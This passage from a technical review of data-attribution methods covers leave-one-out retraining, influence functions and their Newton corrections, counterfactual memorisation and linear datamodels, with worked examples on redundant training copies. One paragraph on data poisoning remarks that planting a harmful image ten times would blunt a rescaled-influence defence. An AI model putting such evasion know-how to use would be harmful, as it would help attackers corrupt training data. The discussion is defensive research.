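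To keep each pair of models matched, they switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and forced the hardware to compute deterministically. When they removed a sequence, they let its batch shrink from eight sequences to seven and left the later batches unchanged. Filling the gap with the next sequence would have shifted every later batch, and the two models would have diverged for reasons unrelated to the missing text.

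For each of 487 test passages, the researchers ranked the 50 removals by their measured effect on the loss, averaged over seeds, and compared that ranking with the one implied by the attribution scores. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) for their method and 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores more data per example. The intervals come from resampling the test passages, so they do not include the variation that would come from drawing a different set of 50 sequences.

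A correlation of 0.4 is clearly above zero but far from 1, and it is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from the scores, because noise in the measured effects lowers the correlation even for a perfect method. If R is the share of the variation in the measured effects that reflects real differences between examples, the expected correlation for a perfect method is about √R. If R were one half, that ceiling would be 0.71, and 0.397 would look considerably better than it does against a ceiling of 1. R could be estimated by splitting the 50 seeds into two halves and correlating the effects from each.

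The result also cannot show whether any single effect differs from zero. Within one test passage, all 50 effects are measured against the same average loss of the full-data models, so that average does not affect their ranking. The correlation depends only on how the 50 reduced training sets compare with one another, and would be the same if every removal had ten times the effect. The researchers also did not look for copies among the 1,024 sequences. Their test shows that attribution scores carry some information about the effects of single removals in a language model, but not whether those effects add up.

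### Sharing runs between examples

Feldman and Zhang had already avoided separate runs for each example by training many models, each on a random 70% of the data. To estimate an example's influence, they took the average accuracy of the models trained with it and subtracted the average accuracy of those trained without it. They used the same models for every example, so the number of training runs no longer grows with the size of the training set.

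With t models, each trained on 70% of the data, the expected squared error of their estimates is at most about 1/(0.3t) + 1/(0.7t). They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, so the typical error was 0.035 or less. Direct leave-one-out would take on the order of 40 million runs to reach the same precision. To check the estimates, they split the models into two sets of 2,000 and used each set to find pairs in which a training image strongly influenced a test image. The two sets gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared in the other.

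A further experiment on CIFAR-100 shows that the number of runs needed depends on what is being measured. Using all 4,000 models, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a training image changed the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 0.15. They then removed all the training images in these pairs and retrained. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, averaged over 100 runs, and accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. If the ±0.28 points they report is the standard deviation between runs, one or two runs per arm would have been enough to detect the drop in overall accuracy.

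The effect of one of these images on overall accuracy is hard to detect. If the 1,015 images contributed equally to the 2.54 points, each would account for 0.0025 points, and detecting that takes about 200,000 runs per arm. Detecting an image's effect on the answer for the one test image it affects takes fewer than 200 runs per arm, even if the answers vary as much as coin flips. An experimenter who finds no effect on average accuracy should try narrower targets before concluding anything about redundancy.

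Sharing runs changes the estimate to the average effect of adding an example to a random subset of the data, where some of its substitutes are missing. Suppose any one of k examples is enough for a behaviour, and each model trains on a random fraction α of the data. Each of the k examples then makes a difference only when the other k − 1 are all absent, so its expected score is about (1 − α)^(k−1).

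| Interchangeable examples | Score from the full data | Score at α = 0.7 | Score at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.08 |

Training on random subsets can thus reveal the influence of an example that has few substitutes. When each subset contains 70% of the training data, an example with one or two substitutes still gets a score well above an error of 0.035, but an example with four does not. The strong pairs that Feldman and Zhang found are those whose training image had few substitutes. Of the 888 test images in their pairs, 774 depended on a single training image, at least by the 0.15 standard. A search for large individual effects will tend to find such cases, no matter how many other behaviours depend on groups of interchangeable examples.

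### Near-duplicates in language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same estimator to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, web pages and Wikipedia). For each collection, they trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. A document's counterfactual memorisation is how accurately models trained on it predict its words, minus how accurately models trained without it do.

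Unusual text scored highest. A news item in all capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its words correctly than models that weren't. Articles written from templates scored near the bottom. Two announcements of new stock options, identical except for the company and the figures, scored about 0.036 each.

Seed noise is unlikely to explain such low scores. Zhang and colleagues split their models into separate sets and compared the document rankings from each set. With 96 models per set, agreement between the rankings was already levelling off near its maximum, and the final scores use 400 models.

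They then tested the role of duplicates directly. About 38,000 of the 2.01 million news articles had at least one near-duplicate, defined by the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. Among these articles, the memorisation score had a correlation of −0.39 with the number of near-duplicates. The researchers suggest that models trained without an article had probably seen a near-duplicate of it. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If an article has ten copies, a model trained on a random quarter of the data that excludes one copy has a 92% chance of including at least one of the other nine. Leave-one-out on the full data should give still lower scores, because all nine are always present.

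Measures based on what a model writes give the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which language models disproportionately reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data. Together, the two findings suggest that repeated documents have a large effect as a group but a small effect individually, as expected when examples are redundant.

The evidence is still indirect, because a document also gets a low score if its words are easy to guess from ordinary English, or if it is so garbled that even models trained on it cannot learn it. Zhang and colleagues found that the hardest documents do score low because models fail to learn them. A negative correlation with the number of duplicates fits redundancy better than either alternative, but templated text may also be easy to guess. Measuring accuracy on an article when every near-copy is missing from the training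 data would settle the question, but their analysis compares models only by whether they were trained on that one article.

### One copy against all copies

To distinguish noise from redundancy, the experiment removes one copy, then all the copies, and compares each result with random removals of the same size. For the ten near-copies from earlier, with a joint effect of 0.5 and noise of 0.05, the table gives the expected drop in the target under each explanation. The proportions for redundancy come from the ridge example.

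| Explanation | One copy removed | Five copies removed | All ten removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive effects hidden by noise | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Redundant copies | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing all ten copies distinguishes irrelevance from noise and redundancy within a few runs. Distinguishing noise from redundancy takes about 20 runs per arm, because the experimenter only has to show that the effect of removing one copy is well below 0.05, a tenth of the group effect. Measuring the single effect of 0.005 would take 1,600 runs per arm. Leaving out a different copy in each run is better than always leaving out the same one, because the average then estimates the mean of the ten leave-one-out effects.

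This shortcut fails for large clusters. With 100 copies, each copy's additive share would be only 0.005, and ruling out an effect that small again takes 1,600 runs per arm. Removing half the copies solves the problem. However many copies there are, this should remove half the group effect if their effects are additive, but almost none of it if the copies are redundant, so a few runs are enough to distinguish the two cases.

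The random removals control for the side effects of deleting data. A smaller training set usually means fewer training steps, as when *LoRIF* removed whole groups, unless the experimenter fixes the number of steps, as in the concrete experiment. Removing ten random examples shows how far such side effects alone move the target. The experimenter should draw several random sets, since any one of them may happen to contain something important. The whole experiment takes about 100 runs, with 20 for each kind of single removal, 20 for the full data, and fewer for the larger removals.

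If removing all the copies has no effect, the copies may be irrelevant, or the search may have missed some. Zhang and colleagues' criterion finds articles that share most of their wording, so it would miss a paraphrase that has the same effect on the model. The experimenter then has to widen the group and retrain.

For small clusters, models already trained on random subsets can provide a version of this experiment. Among 400 models that each saw a random quarter of the documents, about 225 should have seen neither member of a pair of near-duplicates, 150 exactly one and 25 both. If accuracy on the pair's text is much higher for models that saw one member than for those that saw neither, but hardly any higher for those that saw both, the two documents are substitutes. For a cluster of ten, about 22 models should have seen none of the members, which is probably still enough for the comparison.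 For a cluster of twenty, the expected number is only about one, so the comparison would require training models with the copies deliberately removed.

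## Removing coherent groups and checking the influence sum

Removing a whole group of related examples usually changes the target enough to measure, and for some models a single retraining measures the effect exactly. Logistic regression, which predicts a class from a weighted sum of features, is one such model when large weights are penalized. It then has only one best solution for each training set, so the random seed adds no noise. Koh and colleagues used it to compare the influence sum with the actual effect of removing thousands of groups from five datasets.

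| Dataset | Question for the model | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Will the hospital readmit this patient? | 20,000 | 127 |
| Enron | Is this email spam? | 4,137 | 3,289 |
| Dogfish | Does this photograph show a dog or a fish? | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | Which of ten digits is this? | 55,000 | 784 |
| CDR | According to this sentence, does the chemical cause the disease? | 24,177 | 328 |

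The researchers wanted groups that would make the influence function fail, so they looked mostly for examples that would act together. They formed groups in seven ways:

- examples with similar values of one feature
- clusters of examples with similar features
- clusters of examples with similar loss gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole training set
- examples whose removal should raise the loss on a chosen test example, according to the influence function
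- examples whose removal should lower that loss

Each group held between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. There were 1,700 groups per dataset, and 1,200 of them came from the two influence-based methods, which the researchers applied to six test examples. (MNIST had slightly fewer groups, because none of its ten classes is large enough for the biggest single-class groups.)

Koh and colleagues retrained the model without each group and measured the change in the model's score for a test example, the loss on that example, and the loss on the removed examples. Across the datasets and these three measures, the rank correlation between the influence sum and the actual change was between 0.89 and 0.99. The influence sum predicted the size of the change much less accurately. It was consistently too small, sometimes by a wide margin, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

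The estimates also ranked naturally occurring groups well. The labels in CDR come from 28 short rules, each of which labels some of the sentences. When the researchers removed the sentences labelled by one rule at a time, the estimated and actual effects had a rank correlation of 1. They also removed one crowdworker's examples at a time from MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences. Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. A crowdworker's influence was only weakly related to how many examples they had written.

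The influence sum can rank sources of data correctly while getting the size of their effects badly wrong. A good ranking is enough for a developer who wants to know which source matters most, but an auditor who wants to know whether deleting a source would end a behaviour needs the size of the effect.

### How a ranking survives large errors

Because a rank correlation depends only on order, what matters is whether the shortfall is similar from group to group.

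Extending the ridge example shows both outcomes. Suppose the training set has several features, each occurring only in its own set of identical examples, and the target is the prediction for a query that has all of these features. If each set contains ten copies but the labels differ between sets, the influence sum and the actual effect of removing a set are both proportional to that set's label. The influence sum is therefore eleven times too small for every set, but it still ranks the sets in the correct order.

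Now give every example the label 1 and vary the number of copies instead.

| Copies removed (all there are) | Influence sum | Actual drop in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.139 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.909 |

The estimates now rank the sets in exactly the reverse order of their actual effects. The sets with the most copies have the largest effects, but their estimates are the smallest because the model fits them best.

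Nothing like this happened in Koh and colleagues' data, perhaps partly because of how they designed the experiment. Their group sizes vary by a factor of 100, and they chose the examples in most groups for extreme influence in one direction or the other. The estimates therefore cover a wide range, and an error of a factor of two or three will rarely change the order of two groups. Ranking groups of the same size and similar composition should be harder.

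Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) offer another explanation in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. If most examples have similar leverage, the influence function underestimates their individual effects by about the same factor, which changes the scale of the estimates but not their order. They also found that the estimates can give the wrong order on a dataset of cat and dog photographs. Groups chosen in different ways had different ratios of actual to estimated effect, so a group with a larger estimate could have a smaller effect.

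### The Newton step

Koh and colleagues traced most of the missing effect to the influence function's fixed curvature matrix H, which still includes the contribution of the removed group G. Write H_G for that contribution, and count the penalty on large weights as part of H. The Newton step fits a quadratic to the loss on the remaining data at the current parameters, then jumps to its minimum. The resulting change in the parameters is

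(1/n) · (H − H_G)⁻¹ · Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂), summed over z in G

The influence function uses H⁻¹ where the Newton step uses (H − H_G)⁻¹. If the group supplies a share s of the curvature in some direction, the Newton step moves 1/(1 − s) times as far in that direction as the influence function predicts. For a group that supplies a tenth of the curvature, the Newton step is 11% larger. The ten copies in the ridge example supply ten elevenths of the curvature, so the influence function underestimates the shift by a factor of eleven.

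For squared error, the Newton step is exact because the curvature is the same at all parameter values. In logistic regression, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so some error remains. Koh and colleagues prove a bound on this error that shrinks as the penalty grows. On the four datasets where they computed the Newton step, it was close to the result of retraining, with the largest errors on Diabetes. Most of the influence sum's error therefore came from keeping the curvature fixed when the group was removed, and recomputing the curvature at the original parameters was nearly enough to correct it.

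Koh and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the least-squares result for identical copies. For models that classify by the sign of a weighted sum, the Newton estimate of the change in a test score equals the influence sum divided by one minus the copies' collective leverage. The correction factor is between 1 and 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature of the unpenalised loss in any direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. The ridge example has σ = 10 and λ = 1, so its factor of 11 is the largest the theorem allows. In their experiments λ was small compared with σ, so the theorem allows the factor to vary greatly between groups and does not explain why the rankings were so good.

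Two constructed datasets show that the rankings can fail. One has four distinct training points, each repeated, with two points of opposite classes on each of two perpendicular axes. The points' distances from the origin were chosen so that the correction factor grows much faster on one axis than on the other as more copies are removed. Groups with the same influence sum can therefore have very different Newton estimates. Each group contains copies of a single point, so this is the same failure as in the table of ridge examples.

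The other dataset has 120 examples with 60 features. Here the group's share of the curvature differs between directions, so the Newton step changes the direction of the shift as well as its length. This can reverse the sign of the predicted change. Suppose the influence function predicts that removing a group will raise the target by 1 through one direction and lower it by 2 through another, for a net change of −1. If the group supplies 90% of the curvature in the first direction and 10% in the second, the Newton step multiplies the contributions by 10 and 1.11, and the net change becomes +7.8. Koh and colleagues searched for pairs of training examples for which the change of direction was large, then solved for a test example on which the influence and Newton estimates were nearly uncorrelated. For some of the pairs, the estimates had opposite signs. Because they chose these cases to make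 the influence function fail, the result shows that sign errors are possible but not that they are common.

### Separating the shift from the target's response

When the target is a loss, even an exact parameter shift does not make the influence estimate exact, because the influence function also ignores the target's curvature. In the ridge example, if the target is half the squared error on a query with x = 1 and y = 1, removing all ten copies raises it by 0.496, from 0.004 to 0.5. Correcting the parameter shift, the target's response, both, or neither gives four estimates of this rise.

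| | Target treated as linear | Target's curvature included |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function's shift (weight falls by 0.083) | 0.0075 | 0.011 |
| Newton step (weight falls by 0.909) | 0.083 | 0.496 |

The plain influence estimate is 66 times too small. Correcting the shift multiplies it by 11, and then including the target's curvature multiplies it by another 6. Including the curvature alone raises the estimate by less than half, because the curvature term depends on the square of the uncorrected shift, which is far too small.

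The factor of 66 is another extreme case. Koh and colleagues prove that when the target is the loss on the removed examples, the Newton estimate is at most 1 + 3σ/(2λ) + σ²/(2λ²) times the influence estimate, ignoring terms that are zero for a quadratic loss. This bound is 66 when σ = 10 and λ = 1.

Their Newton estimate corrects both errors by calculating the new parameters and then evaluating the target there. They also tried a version that takes less compute, evaluating the target at the parameters that the influence function predicts. This reduced the error for the test loss but barely reduced it for the loss on the removed examples. The ridge example shows how that can happen. If a group supplies most of the curvature, the predicted parameters are wrong, so evaluating the target exactly at those parameters helps little.

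### Cheaper corrections to the shift

The Newton step takes a lot of computation because it needs a new inverse of the curvature matrix for every group. In a linear model this is manageable for small groups, because the exact deletion formula only requires inverting a matrix with one row per removed example. It is much harder for a neural network with millions of parameters and many candidate groups. The Newton estimate for a group is also not the sum of the estimates for its individual examples, so one cannot find the most influential group by ranking single examples.

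*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) corrects the estimate of how the parameters shift, but not of how the target responds. According to Heo and colleagues, the method tracks how the best parameters change with the group's weight in the training loss, using the second derivative as well as the first. In the ridge example, a plain second-order expansion like this keeps the first two terms of the infinite series for the deletion formula. The first term alone predicts that the model's weight falls by 0.083, and the two together predict 0.158, but the true drop is 0.909. The estimated rise in the loss is 0.014, or 0.027 with the target's curvature included.

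The correction may also be unstable in neural networks. Heo and colleagues point out that a network's loss can have many local minima, so the best parameters need not change smoothly as the group's weight changes. A second derivative may then predict the change poorly. They add that Basu and colleagues themselves reported worse performance on non-linear models.

Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence function keeps the scores additive by computing a separate Newton step for each example and summing the steps. In logistic regression, this means dividing each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is a version of leverage adapted to the logistic loss, so it takes hardly more computation than the influence function. It corrects only the parameter shift, and only for the curvature that each example removes by itself.

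That corrects almost nothing for the ten copies. In a squared-error model, the Newton steps for single examples equal the exact leave-one-out effects, so the predicted fall in the weight is again 0.091, and the estimated rise in the loss is 0.008.

The method still performed well in tests. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on five datasets of photographs, emails and sound recordings, and removed 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, at random or in clusters. The rescaled estimates were mostly close to the effects of retraining, while the influence sum was usually too small. On the cat and dog photographs, where the influence sum put groups in the wrong order, the rescaled estimates were accurate. Their largest errors were on the sound recordings, and on film reviews when the training set was small compared with the number of features.

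These results are compatible with the failure on the ridge example because a sum of influence estimates can be too small for two reasons. When a model has about as many features as training examples, each example can have high individual leverage, and dividing by 1 − h corrects for it. Copies have low individual leverage but high collective leverage, which no correction calculated one example at a time can account for.

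The theorem behind the method bounds the gap between the rescaled sum and the group's own Newton step only when the group is small and its members contribute curvature in different directions. For random data with n examples and d features, it covers groups of up to roughly n/√d examples. It covers only smaller groups when the examples overlap more. In the ridge example, it covers removing at most five of the ten copies.

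Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested the method on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a training set. They added one mislabelled test image to a set of truck and car photographs and estimated the effect of removing it. The rescaled estimate was much closer to the true effect than the influence function's estimate. An attacker who planted the same image ten times would lower each copy's leave-one-out effect, so the method's advantage could largely disappear. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the method to be a secure general defence.

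### Adding the target's curvature

Heo and colleagues take the opposite approach. They keep the influence function's parameter shift and correct only the target's response. Let u_i be H⁻¹∇ℓ(z_i, θ̂), which is n times the shift that the influence function predicts from removing example i, and let H_f be the curvature of the target. Their interaction-aware influence function adds one term to the usual sum:

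(1/(2n²)) · Σ u_iᵀ · H_f · u_j, summed over all i and j in G

Each pair of examples contributes a product that measures how similarly they affect the target. Ten identical examples give 100 equal products, so the term grows with the square of the group's size, while the influence sum grows linearly. The term makes the estimate non-additive with little extra computation, since each u_i can be computed in advance.

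In the ridge example the term raises the estimate from 0.0075 to 0.011, or 2% of the true change. That looks discouraging, but the method did well at ranking groups when Heo and colleagues compared it with retraining on six pairs of dataset and model:

- handwritten digits (MNIST) with logistic regression, and again with a small neural network
- pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) with a small network
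- a property of concrete, and the severity of Parkinson's symptoms, each with a small network
- CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with ResNet-9, an image-recognition network

Each coherent group consisted of a random training example and the examples for which the model's outputs were most similar to its output for that one. There were 50 groups per pair, each with 400 examples (100 for Concrete, a small dataset). A group's effect was the change in average loss on held-out data when the model was trained from scratch without it.

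The influence sum's rank correlation with retraining ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder pairs. The interaction-aware estimate had the highest correlation on all six pairs, with gains of up to 0.67. With 50 groups, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so a gain of 0.67 is clearly not chance, though smaller differences between methods could be. Adding Basu and colleagues' term to the influence sum gave erratic results. Adding it to the interaction-aware estimate either changed the correlation little or made it much worse. TRAK and TracIn, two other attribution methods that sum scores over the group, did about as well as the influence sum.

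The near-zero correlations are a useful check on the correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 that Koh and colleagues found. Here all the groups for a given dataset were the same size, so differences in size could not help with the ranking. Most of the models were also neural networks, so it is unclear how much each change lowered the correlations.

The choice of target probably helps explain why such a small correction in the ridge example improves rankings so much. The training loss has a gradient of zero after training, and the average loss on held-out data is similar, so its gradient may also be small. The influence sum is then a small number whose positive and negative parts nearly cancel, while the curvature term reflects that a large shift in any direction tends to raise the loss. Including the curvature term can therefore put groups in the right order even if every estimate is far too small.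 The term would add little for a target such as a single prediction, which may be nearly linear in the parameters.

### Choosing instruction data for a language model

The interaction term can also help choose new training data. The linear part of the estimate rewards examples that should lower the loss, while the curvature term penalises those similar to examples already chosen. Heo and colleagues pick one example at a time and update the penalty after each pick.

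They first tested this on MNIST and FashionMNIST, selecting between 500 and 5,000 examples from a pool of 5,000 and training a small network on the selection. Choosing the examples with the best influence scores gave a higher test loss than choosing at random. With small budgets, influence scores selected examples from only a few classes, so the network could not learn to recognise the others. The interaction-aware method covered the classes about as evenly as random selection and achieved a lower loss than every alternative they tested.

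For the larger experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on instructions paired with sample answers. They selected 13,534 examples (5%) separately for each of seven tasks from a pool of about 270,000. To get the gradients for scoring, they first trained the model briefly on a small random sample. They then fine-tuned the original model on the selected examples. The table shows percentage scores averaged over five seeds. The three similarity-based methods choose examples whose gradients or text representations resemble those of the target task.

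| Task | Random | Influence sum | Best of three similarity-based methods | Interaction-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 24.7 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
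| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 79.9 |

The interaction-aware method was best on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all of them, though its lead on ARC-Easy was only 0.3 points. The plain influence sum beat random selection only on SQuAD, and on GSM8K its score was less than half that of random selection. Both methods used the same gradients and differed only in the interaction term, so the term accounts for the improvement. Computing it took only 0.07 GPU-hours per task once the gradients were available.

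This experiment is strong evidence that adding up single-example scores is a poor way to choose fine-tuning data, plausibly because the examples overlap. It is weaker evidence for the particular formula, because none of the competing methods explicitly penalized choosing similar examples, and a simpler diversity rule might have done as well. The experiment also measured only the performance of a model trained on the selected data, so it didn't test whether the formula correctly predicts the effect of removing data from a finished model.

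### Reweighting clusters within a group

A group may contain both near-copies, whose effects the influence function badly underestimates, and unrelated examples, whose effects it estimates well. A single correction factor would have to be a compromise. Choi and colleagues, writing in October 2026, propose a separate factor for each part of the group:

1. Divide the group into k clusters of examples with similar gradients. The main experiments use k = 2.
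2. Use the influence function to calculate the parameter shift for each cluster. The shifts add up to the usual estimate for the group.
3. Multiply each cluster's shift by a weight, and choose all the weights together to minimise a quadratic approximation of the loss that leaves out the group's curvature.
4. Multiply the combined shift by the target's gradient.

The third step resembles a Newton step that can move only in the k directions given by the clusters. Solving for two weights is much easier than inverting a new curvature matrix with a row for every parameter. The method corrects the parameter shift but still uses a linear approximation of the target. The ridge example has only one parameter, so a single weight of 11 gives the exact shift. The estimated rise in the loss is then 0.083, a sixth of the true value.

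Choi and colleagues compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response rather than with retraining. This response starts from the trained model and adjusts its parameters to cancel the removed examples' part of the loss. Penalties keep the new parameters, and the model's outputs on the training data, close to the originals. Earlier research found that practical influence estimates for neural networks match this response better than they match leave-one-out retraining. Agreement with it therefore shows that a method describes the model's local response well, but training from scratch without the group could give a quite different result.

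The tests used logistic regression on Dogfish with 30% of the data removed, a small network on MNIST with 10% removed, and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed. Each test compared estimated and reference changes in the loss on 100 test examples, using 100 groups. The researchers report R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike a rank correlation, falls when the predicted changes are the wrong size. Weighting two clusters separately, instead of rescaling the whole group by one factor, raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 on Dogfish, from 0.993 to 0.995 on MNIST and from 0.965 to 0.975 on CIFAR-10. Rescaling by one factor was already better than the plain influence sum in all three cases.

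However, the groups were random samples of the training data, for which a single factor can work well. Removing a random 30% of the examples removes roughly 30% of the curvature in any direction that many examples share, so multiplying the influence sum by about 1.4 would correct much of the error. Coherent groups can need very different factors in different directions, so the separate weights might help more there, although two might be too few.

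Choi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of large errors, and found that in random groups of 1% of the data, the influence sum tended to be less accurate when the group members' individual scores varied more. This sign would not identify redundant groups, because ten identical copies have identical scores, yet the influence sum misses 91% of their effect on the weight in the ridge example. A better test of the cluster method on redundant data would remove coherent groups and retrain, as Heo and colleagues did, and check the size of the estimates as well as their order.

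## Predicting behaviour from random training subsets

Influence functions and their corrections use one trained model to estimate what retraining would do. To fit a linear datamodel, researchers instead train many models on random subsets of the data, then find the additive scores that best predict how those models behave. With enough models, these scores have the lowest average squared error of any additive scores on such subsets. Any remaining error comes from assuming that the examples' effects add up, not from a poor approximation of training.

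Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Datamodels*. It has five steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing the same share α of the examples. This share is the inclusion fraction.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record the target.
3. Write each subset as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every example it contains.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the target from the ones and zeros.
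5. Check the predictions on subsets that the regression did not use.

A linear datamodel's prediction for a subset S is θ₀ + Σ θ_i, summed over the examples i in S, where θ_i is the score of example i. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) point out in *DSDM* that a linear datamodel gives each example a fixed effect, whatever else the training set contains.

The regression, called the lasso, minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which makes sense if each prediction depends on only a few training examples. Ilyas and colleagues found that a regression on 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ predicted the behaviour of models trained on new subsets more accurately than a regression on 300,000 models without the penalty.

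Their main target was the margin on a single image, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. They preferred it to a record of right and wrong answers because it includes the classifier's confidence, and because least squares is poorly suited to a target with only two values.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

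CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Ilyas and colleagues trained separate pools of models at four inclusion fractions.

| Inclusion fraction α | Images in each subset | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 750,000 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.75 | 37,500 | 600,000 |

This was feasible because the network was small. Training one model on half the data took 17 seconds, and a machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 of them in a day. Each model can classify all the images, so the same models could be reused and only the regression had to be repeated, once for each test image and once for each training image. The regression for a training image used only models that had not trained on it. Including a second dataset of satellite photographs, the total was about four million models.

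On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. The researchers trained 100 models on each new subset and averaged their margins to remove most of the seed noise.

That figure pools all the test images, and some images are easy to classify whichever half of the data a model trains on. If margins varied ten times as much between images as between subsets, predicting only the average margin of each image, with no information about the training examples, would give a correlation of 0.995. The pooled correlation is therefore weak evidence about the coefficients. Better evidence comes from separate plots of three randomly chosen test images, where predicted and actual margins still had a strong linear relationship.

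Ilyas and colleagues also used the coefficients to predict the effect of removing chosen groups of images from the full training set. This is a harder test because the resulting training sets are very different from random halves. The groups contained between 10 and 1,280 images. Some held the images most similar to the test image, and others held those with the highest or lowest scores by various methods. Across all groups and test images, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite photographs. As in Koh and colleagues' experiments, the wide range of group sizes and directions of effect raises the correlation. Even so, additive predictions clearly work well for many removals when the model is an image classifier and the target is a margin. They worked well enough for Ilyas and colleagues to use them to search for small groups whose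 removal changes a prediction.

### What a linear fit makes of substitutes

Suppose again that any one of k examples is enough to produce a behaviour. In a large training set, a random subset includes each of the k examples almost independently with probability α. The least-squares coefficient for one of them is then the average target when a subset includes it, minus the average target when a subset leaves it out. Feldman and Zhang's method of sharing runs estimates the same difference, so the coefficient equals the score already worked out for that method:

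θ_i = (1 − α)^(k−1)

Ilyas and colleagues prove that when α = 0.5 and the number of models is unlimited, Feldman and Zhang's estimates equal the least-squares coefficients up to a constant factor.

The accuracy of the fit follows from the same probabilities. The predictions have a variance of k·α(1 − α)·θ_i², and the target has a variance of q(1 − q), where q = (1 − α)^k is the chance that all k examples are missing. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the variance that the fit explains:

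R² = k·α·(1 − α)^(k−1) / (1 − (1 − α)^k)

With two substitutes and random halves of the training set, R² is two thirds. The table gives results for ten substitutes. In every row, the true effect of removing all ten from the full training set is 1.

| Inclusion fraction α | Coefficient of each example | Sum of the ten coefficients | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 3.9 | 59% |
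| 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.000004 | 0.00004 | 0.003% |

The formula fitted at α = 0.5 predicts a target of 0.99 for a training set with none of the ten examples, although the true value is 0. Its typical error on random halves is only 0.03, because almost all of them contain at least one of the ten. The formula fitted at α = 0.1 predicts a target of 4.1 for the full training set, which is impossible because the behaviour's frequency cannot exceed 1.

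An inclusion fraction of about 0.23 would make the ten coefficients add up to 1, the correct total. Each coefficient would then be 0.1, the same as the Shapley value, so the formula would still be wrong for smaller deletions.

These are the coefficients without a penalty. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that, with unlimited models, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/(2α(1 − α)) and sets any coefficient smaller than that in magnitude to exactly zero. At α = 0.5, a λ of 0.001 is enough to set the coefficients of all ten substitutes to zero. Anyone reading the scores would conclude that these examples have nothing to do with the behaviour.

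### The choice of inclusion fraction

The effect of α also shows up in real images. For one CIFAR-10 test image, Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest coefficients at α = 0.1 belonged to a set of near-duplicates in the training data. At α = 0.5, the largest coefficients all belonged to other images. For some other test images, it was instead the fit at α = 0.5 that identified the close matches.

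They explain the difference with two kinds of image. A photograph of a plane against a blue sky resembles many others, and a random half of the training set will always contain plenty of them. The margin barely changes from one half to the next, so no single photograph gets much weight. Smaller subsets sometimes lack nearly the whole group, and the regression can then divide the group's effect among its members. An unusual image may depend on only a few training images. In small subsets, its margin varies for many other reasons, and a fit may spread the weight over a large group instead of finding those few. A simulation with linear regression on overlapping groups of data agreed with this explanation, as low inclusion fractions gave better predictions for large groups and high ones for small groups.

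Heidari and colleagues describe this dependence with a curve for each example. The curve for example i, g_i(t), is the average change in the target from adding that example to a training set that contains each of the other examples with probability t. The least-squares coefficient at inclusion fraction α is g_i(α), and the leave-one-out effect is g_i(1), because all the other examples are present at t = 1.

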